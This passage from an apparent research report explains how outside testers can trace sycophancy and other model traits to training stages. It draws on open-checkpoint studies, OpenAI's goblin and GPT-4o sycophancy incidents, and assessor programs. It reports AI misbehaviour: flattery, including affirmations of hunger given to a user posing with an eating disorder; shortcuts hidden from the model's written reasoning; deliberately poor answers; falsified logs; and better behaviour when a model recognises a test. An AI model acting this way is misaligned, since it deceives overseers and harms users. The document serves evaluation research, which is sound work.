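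The real models show the same effect. Yao and colleagues found that post-training widened the typical gap between a model's top answer and its second choice by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and the questions. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models did, though the claim's effect on that gap was no smaller.

Deference was present in every base model. Ten comparisons between claims tested, for example, whether a professor's claim influences a model more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. The direction of the difference was the same in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. But some of this apparent deference is a response to seeing an option's letter. "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about which answer is correct, had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

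The results for capitulation were different. Of the four base models, the three that could answer reliably in a conversation mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest after SFT, and DPO then reduced it, as in both other studies. In OLMo 2, it increased at every stage.

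Post-trained models followed a named alternative ("I think the answer is B") much more often when it came as a reply (61–100% of questions) than when it came before the question (12–52%). This may also help explain why base models scored as high as 59–78% on SycEval, since its rebuttals name an answer and half of them measure something closer to deference than to capitulation.

An outsider can calculate the gap and the push for a closed model if its API returns token probabilities. Otherwise they have to estimate both from repeated answers, which works poorly when the model nearly always gives the same answer. If it answers A in all 200 samples, the true rate of other answers could be as high as about 1.5%, so the gap is at least about 4.2 but could be 5 or 15.

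### What 741 checkpoints add

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages from early pretraining to release. They showed each checkpoint a short moral story, such as one about someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They prewrote the model's first verdict, calling the act either wrong or acceptable, and then had the user disagree. They used a neutral remark from the user as the control, because models often abandon a prewritten verdict even without pressure.

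In most lineages, the models already gave in to users before post-training, but the behavior appeared at different points:

- In Olmo 3 7B, a user's opposing opinion at first raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 points more than the neutral remark did. Within 2,000 steps of the start of mid-training, which introduced instruction data, the figure was 59 points.
- K2-Horizon 3.7B gave in from its earliest released checkpoint.
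- Apertus 8B mostly resisted until SFT, which raised the effect from 10 points to 27.

From base model to final release, the typical change was 11 points, in either direction.

Yao and colleagues found little capitulation in base models, but they challenged the models' own answers. A model may be less likely to keep a verdict that somebody else wrote for it, so its gap may be small or even negative. Huang and Cai's figures also come from users who state an opinion, which triggers capitulation more strongly than a vague objection does.

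Huang and Cai also examined which stories made each model give in, and post-training had a clearer effect there. They tried to predict the final model's pattern from an earlier checkpoint, after allowing for verdicts that changed without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a different model built on the same Llama 3.1 base removed 19%. Hermes 3 also comes from that base, but it reacted to the peanut story differently from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. The user's opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and from 49% to 60% in Llama 3.1 Instruct.

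Two snapshots can therefore have the same average score but give in on different prompts. A tester who finds no overall change should still compare the results prompt by prompt, with enough repeated samples to rule out chance. A changed pattern wouldn't show which training stage caused it, because the pattern also kept changing during pretraining in most lineages.

### Swapping the instruction data

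*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests more directly how much the base model matters. It covers 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer. Each score, from −1 to 1, compares a prompt that contains the biasing element with one that doesn't.

They started from two released models with different biases. OLMo-7B, trained on an instruction dataset called Tulu-2, scored −0.13 for the certainty effect, a tendency to overvalue sure outcomes. T5-11B, trained on a dataset called Flan, scored 0.17. Someone who compared only those two models couldn't tell whether the base or the instruction data caused the difference. Cross-tuning fills in the missing combinations by training each base on the other's dataset:

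| | Tulu-2 data | Flan data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B base | Original combination | Swapped |
| T5-11B base | Swapped | Original combination |

Biases should be similar across models that share instruction data if that data causes them, or across models that share a base if the base does. The researchers trained each combination of base and instruction data with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, to separate both effects from random variation.

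The base model mattered more than the instruction data. Across all 32 biases, models with the same base were about 11% closer together than models with different bases, while sharing instruction data brought models only about 4% closer. Most models also kept their base's direction on the certainty effect after the swap. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on two datasets.

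An 11% difference is modest, and the scores for individual biases varied between seeds. The design may also understate the effect of instruction data, because Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The two base models differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so an effect of the base model may not come from the text. None of the swaps involved preference training or capability RL, and the results concern cognitive biases, not sycophancy.

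Outsiders can't run this experiment on closed models. Even where a company sells fine-tuning, customers can only add training to a finished model. They can't retrain its base model on different SFT data, so they can't test the two swapped combinations.

### An exercise with covered columns

The opinion test from *Don't Blame The Preferences* shows how easily an outsider could go wrong. The table below gives only the base and final scores, which is already more than an outsider would have for a closed model:

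| Model | Base | Stages in between | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | Covered | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | Covered | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | Covered | 93.5% |

All three models start at about 72% and end about 21 points higher. All three had preference training, which has an obvious reason to increase agreement with users. The three cases may look like independent confirmation, but the Allen Institute for AI made both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and SmolLM3's preference data comes from Tülu 3's. A reader should settle on a cause before looking at the full results:

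| Model | Base | Mid-training | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 96.1% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | In base | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | No separate stage | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Preference training wasn't the main source of the increase in any of the three models. It added nothing in SmolLM3, 2.2 points in Olmo 3 and 7.2 points in Tülu 3. In SmolLM3, the whole increase came from a mid-training stage after the base model. Without the column for that stage, SFT would seem to have added 20 points, when it actually removed 4.

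Olmo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came from the reinforcement learning at the end of training. The increase was largest on political views, at 17.8 points. A tester who expected capability RL to have its strongest effects near tasks with checkable answers would probably have ruled out this stage as the cause. The same stage hardly changed how often Olmo 3 gave in to a vague challenge.

Tülu 3's SFT score is 92% of its DPO score, the lowest ratio of the nine. This ratio can make DPO's contribution seem small because the base model was already at 72%. DPO supplied about a third of the total rise.

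Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can also miss a stage that worked against the overall trend. Olmo 3's SycEval score fell from 78.4% in the base model to 67.9% in the final one, which would suggest that post-training made the model more resistant. But SFT lowered the score by 17.9 points, and DPO and reinforcement learning then raised it by a total of 7.4.

The broader claim that training after the base model made it agree more with users' opinions is true of all three models, but preference training was not the main cause in any of them. Each row describes a single training run, though, and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning might have had a different effect on a model that had skipped DPO.

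Testers can use the same exercise to check their own methods. Before publishing a claim about a closed model, they can run their prompts on several finished open models, write down which training stage they would blame, and then test the earlier checkpoints. If they often blame the wrong stage, their conclusion about the closed model deserves little weight.

### From small open models to frontier systems

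The nine comparisons used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the retraining experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion. Some of the other findings hold at larger sizes. Yao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at up to 72 billion. Post-training made the models much firmer at every size, and the larger models were no harder to push. Huang and Cai found that a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 also resembled its own DPO checkpoint more than it resembled another model from the same base. They used each of these two models to predict the fifth of stories on which the final model would give in most. The DPO checkpoint gave 90% correct predictions, compared with 50% for the other model.

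Other results change with model size. When a claim came from someone described as usually wrong, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct discounted it by only about 0.2 on the scale used for the gap, while the versions with 14 to 72 billion parameters discounted it by about 4. Testing only the smallest model would have missed almost all of this effect.

Commercial models are also trained differently from the open models that Yao and colleagues tested, none of which reason before answering, as most frontier models now do. Commercial developers may use far more reinforcement learning, and some combine preference rewards and checkable rewards in one run, so even those developers have no checkpoint between the two kinds of training.

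Stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data for SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Even for small models, some of the sycophancy that these studies trace to SFT may therefore have come from another company's preference training.

The percentages from these studies, and the stage responsible in each, are therefore poor guides to a frontier model. The variation between recipes is more informative. Three small models reached nearly the same opinion score by different routes, so a frontier model's final score is unlikely to be enough to identify its route.

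## What disclosed causes show about the limits of outside inference

A developer's explanation of a trait that users had already noticed is the closest thing to an answer key for closed models. OpenAI has published two such explanations in detail, and Google has described a training accident that changed what a model wrote about its own conduct. Testers can compare each account with what outsiders could see.

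### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear sign came in November, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%.

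The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI checked where the words appeared. ChatGPT offered several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, making goblins about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy as in all other settings combined. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly.

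The prompt partly explained the mentions of goblins, but not why they became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected its training for the personalities, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal for the Nerdy style gave the responses with those words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.

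OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Mentions were much rarer without the prompt, but they rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Developers also reuse responses from reinforcement learning as SFT examples, which can make a habit stronger in the next round. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

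| Finding | Records OpenAI used | What an outsider could have done |
|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" up 175% after GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT traffic | Detected it with thousands of responses |
| Two-thirds of mentions in the Nerdy setting | Traffic for each personality | Compared personalities on the same prompts |
| Higher rewards for creature words | Responses and rewards from reinforcement learning | Guessed |
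| Spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt | Samples taken throughout training | Seen the words in other settings, but not how they got there |
| Creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data | The SFT data | Guessed |

Even the first finding would have taken many responses to reproduce. If "goblin" appeared in one response per 1,000 before GPT-5.1 and then became 175% more common, detecting that rise 80% of the time would take about 9,600 responses from each snapshot. Comparing Nerdy with the other settings would take far fewer. If the word appeared in 0.1% of responses under the other settings, a ratio of 78 would put it at 7.8% under Nerdy, and about 100 responses from each would usually show the difference.

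That comparison would probably have misled the tester, because a trait that comes and goes with the system prompt normally points to the deployment layer. A better test would be to send the same Nerdy-style prompt to an older and a newer snapshot. If the newer one mentioned goblins far more often, the prompt alone couldn't explain the rise, and training for playful characters would be a likely cause. But the tester still couldn't have determined whether that training used a reward or SFT examples written in the same style.

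One online commenter guessed that the models had picked up the word "goblin" from a blog post in which Simon Willison called GPT-5 his "research goblin". The commenter dropped the idea on learning that people had noticed goblins in April 2025, months before the post. Checking dates takes little effort and can rule out an explanation that prompting would not.

OpenAI's evidence is much better than an outsider's, but it isn't an experiment. Responses that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favored the playfulness and only incidentally the word. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing the creatures in those responses and scoring them again. It removed the reward from later training but also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later decline wouldn't show which change mattered. The reward also doesn't explain where the first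 mentions of goblins came from, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen words that a model already sometimes writes.

### A cause in an earlier model's training

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking used the words less often. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used them more often than GPT-5.4. An outsider following these events would have had good reason to rule out Nerdy as the cause of GPT-5.5's use of the words.

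That would have been wrong, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its SFT data contained many of the creature words, probably in responses from earlier models. SFT could therefore be a correct explanation for GPT-5.5's habit, even though the habit originally grew from a reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the data and how much from the reward. A tester comparing two consecutive snapshots has to allow for causes that predate both.

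When OpenAI employees then noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company added an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports. Anyone who measured the habit in Codex after that would have underestimated it. But Codex keeps its instructions in a file on the user's computer, and OpenAI published a command that removes the lines about goblins, so a tester could compare the same model with and without them. Such instructions are also useful clues because they list habits the developer has noticed.

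### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and users quickly noticed the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a dangerous example, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and got them. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

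A tester who collected responses through ChatGPT over those days could have reached the new weights with the old system prompt, the new weights with the revised prompt, or the old weights. Pooling the responses would have made the update look milder than it was.

OpenAI's explanation changed within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one of May 2, which disclosed that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

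An invented example shows how two changes that each look harmless can have this effect. The main signal scores a candid reply 0.80 and a flattering one 0.60, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.40 and 0.90. Training favors whichever reply gets the higher total:

| Reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% main signal, 20% thumbs signal | 0.72 | 0.66 |
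| Main signal only, after a change that makes it more lenient toward flattery | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both changes | 0.72 | 0.74 |

With either change alone, training still favors the candid reply, but the two together make it favor flattery. An engineer who tested each change separately would have approved both.

Outsiders who attributed the shift to training on users' approval were therefore partly right, but they couldn't have known that the main signal had weakened. OpenAI's own conclusions were tentative, and it wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, part of the deployment layer, sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

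OpenAI's records gave it an advantage in explaining the change, but it was no better than its users at noticing the model's sycophancy. Its automated tests of behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

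Google's case is harder for outsiders, because the visible behavior appeared to improve. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

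Suppose a company released a snapshot trained this way, and a tester looked for shortcuts by searching its reasoning. If the model took 100 shortcuts both before and after the penalty, but discussed 80 of them before and only 31 after, the tester would wrongly report that shortcuts had fallen by 61%. The tester might then credit better alignment training, when the apparent drop came from a penalty that affected text it wasn't meant to cover.

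The company's customers might not notice anything, because many APIs hide the reasoning or return only a summary. Even a complete record can leave out what influenced an answer, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already reported. It is safer to measure what the model did. On a coding task, for example, the tester can check whether the program works on new inputs or only on those in the visible tests.

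### Two training histories with the same outputs

Better measurements would have helped in each of these cases, but no measurement of the finished model can always reveal how it was trained, because two different training histories can produce models with identical probabilities for every response to every prompt.

A simplified model shows how. Suppose that after SFT, a model opens its replies with a compliment as often as its training examples did. The company then uses a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards certain responses but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Let *r* be the extra reward for a compliment and *β* the strength of the penalty. If training runs until it reaches the best balance between them,

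odds of a compliment afterward = odds before × e^(*r*/*β*)

Two companies start from the same base model and end up with the same rate:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples that open with a compliment | 30% | 10% |
| Rate after SFT | 30% | 10% |
| *r*/*β* in preference training | 0 | 1.35 |
| Rate in the released model | 30% | 30% |
| Rate if the company had skipped preference training | 30% | 10% |

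For Company B, the odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by e^1.35, or about 3.86, gives 3 to 7, or a rate of 30%. If the models are alike in every other way, a tester could send them a billion prompts without learning which is which. Any set of responses is equally likely from either model, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the tester's odds don't change.

Yet preference training raised the rate of compliments by 20 points at Company B and had no effect at Company A. A day of testing the checkpoints saved after SFT would be enough to show which stage was responsible in each case, because one checkpoint would give compliments three times as often as the other.

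Real training histories seldom match this well. A reward for compliments might also increase thanks, apologies and agreement, while SFT examples might leave a few favorite phrases. A tester can look for these traces, but has to know in advance which ones each history would leave. That is difficult to predict. In the goblin case, the reward produced a favorite phrase and SFT probably spread it.

### Models that recognize tests

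A similar problem arises when a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examines how this developed in o3, using checkpoints from capability RL, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of its training tasks were alignment tests. Earlier work had shown that thoughts about being tested affected how often o3 misbehaved.

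They also measured metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or monitoring from outside the scenario in the prompt. This table compares a late checkpoint from capability RL with the released model:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Answering badly on purpose, to avoid a stated penalty for scoring too high | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
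| Falsifying a log to hide a reading above the limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The later training barely changed metagaming in the first test, more than doubled it in the second and almost eliminated it in the third, so no general statement about its effect would fit all three tests.

The log test is a real case where the same output has more than one possible explanation. The model may have stopped falsifying logs because it learned to be honest, or it may still be reasoning about graders without writing it down. OpenAI couldn't yet tell these apart when it published the results, even with all the checkpoints, and is working on ways to do so.

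Outsiders comparing snapshots can mistake better recognition of tests for better behavior. Let *q* be the share of test prompts that a model recognizes, *a* its rate of bad behavior on those, and *b* its rate on the rest. The tester measures

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Suppose *a* is 2% and *b* is 20% for both snapshots. If the older one recognizes 10% of the prompts as tests and the newer one recognizes 60%, the measured rate falls from 18.2% to 9.2%. The measured rate roughly halves, but users whose requests don't look like tests would see no change.

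Ordinary use seems to trigger such reasoning far less often. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, although it warns that the models differ and the rates aren't directly comparable. Testers should therefore include prompts from real conversations and be suspicious of improvements that appear only on obvious tests. Searching the reasoning for remarks about testing helps only while the model still writes them.

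### Retired snapshots

By the time a developer explains a trait, outsiders may no longer be able to query the model that showed it. The sycophantic GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for only a few days, and OpenAI published its fuller account after the rollback. OpenAI explained the goblins more than a month after it retired the Nerdy personality.

Once a model is retired, testers also can't query it to check explanations they think of later. Saved scores help little with this, but saved responses can be valuable. Someone who had kept 10,000 ordinary responses from each OpenAI release could have counted mentions of raccoons and pigeons as soon as the company named them. A good archive keeps the full text of repeated samples across many subjects and several personas, but it can't show how the model would have answered a prompt that nobody sent.

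### How firmly to state a conclusion

A tester can match the wording of a claim to the evidence by using four levels. The examples are claims that someone might have made about the goblins:

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Confirmed snapshots, matched prompts, and a difference larger than sampling and judge error can explain | GPT-5.1 writes "goblin" more often than GPT-5 |
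| Consistent with | The explanation predicts the pattern, and no known fact contradicts it | The rise is consistent with training for a playful style |
| Favored over named rivals | A comparison, planned in advance, on which the named explanations predict different results | Training for the Nerdy style is favored over the Nerdy prompt alone and over newer web text |
| Caused by | Models that differ only in the suspected stage, or an equivalent experiment by the developer | The Nerdy reward caused the rise |

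Calling an explanation "consistent with" the evidence is a weak claim, because several incompatible explanations usually fit the same evidence. The idea that outcome-based reinforcement learning caused o3's false claims about running code is only consistent with the evidence.

For "favored", the rivals' names have to be part of the claim. Suppose a tester considers three explanations and gives each a 20% chance, leaving 40% for causes that nobody has thought of. The comparison then produces a result that had a 60% chance under the first explanation, 10% under each of the other two and, as a rough guess, 30% under the unknown causes. The first explanation is now six times as likely as either rival. But its overall probability is

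(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.12/0.28 = 43%

So the tester can correctly say that the result favors the first explanation over both rivals and still think that explanation is probably wrong. Before making a claim at this level, the tester should also have tried the same comparison on open models and found that it usually identifies the right stage.

A tester with only black-box access to a finished model can't justify "caused by", because they have no version trained without the suspected stage for comparison. The retraining experiments on Olmo 3 did justify it, because they changed only the preference data. OpenAI's account of the goblins strongly supports the Nerdy reward as the cause, but it is weaker evidence than such an experiment. Its account of GPT-4o is weaker still, since it lists several changes without separate measurements of their effects.

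At every level, the claim should name the specific behavior measured, because the open-checkpoint studies disagreed partly over what counted as sycophancy.

### What embedded assessors could add

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies with access to some of the missing records. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic") that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

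Even without a veto, a developer can keep evidence from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but details of rewards and training data would probably be just as sensitive. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to records doesn't guarantee a clear answer.

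OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own:

| Assessor | Subject | Relevant access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior | Whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, among other questions | Checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions |
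| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sampled checkpoints, responses from the run and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal activations |

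Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint can't catch problems that arise much earlier in development. Access to earlier checkpoints would also help trace behaviors to training stages. By testing several checkpoints from one run, METR could show when a behavior appeared and whether it grew, but it couldn't tell from that run alone what pretraining or SFT had contributed. An assessor who also had the rewards could repeat OpenAI's goblin analysis for a more serious trait, such as false claims of success.

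The first pilots are narrow. Apollo's team of six has four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), and Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) describes the program as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable. All four projects concern safety or the monitoring of training, so the teams would probably not look into a model's harmless verbal habit.

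Transluce and Apollo will also leave things out of their published reports. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will get the full version. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

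*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for safety, but the public may read about a cause only after the affected snapshot has changed or disappeared.

Assessors could still help outsiders by answering narrow questions without revealing how to copy a model. They might confirm that two released snapshots share a base model, or that the company changed a certain reward between them. Either answer would replace an "unknown" in a tester's record of what changed, and the tester could use it to design a comparison. Readers would have to trust the assessor, because they couldn't inspect the company's records themselves.
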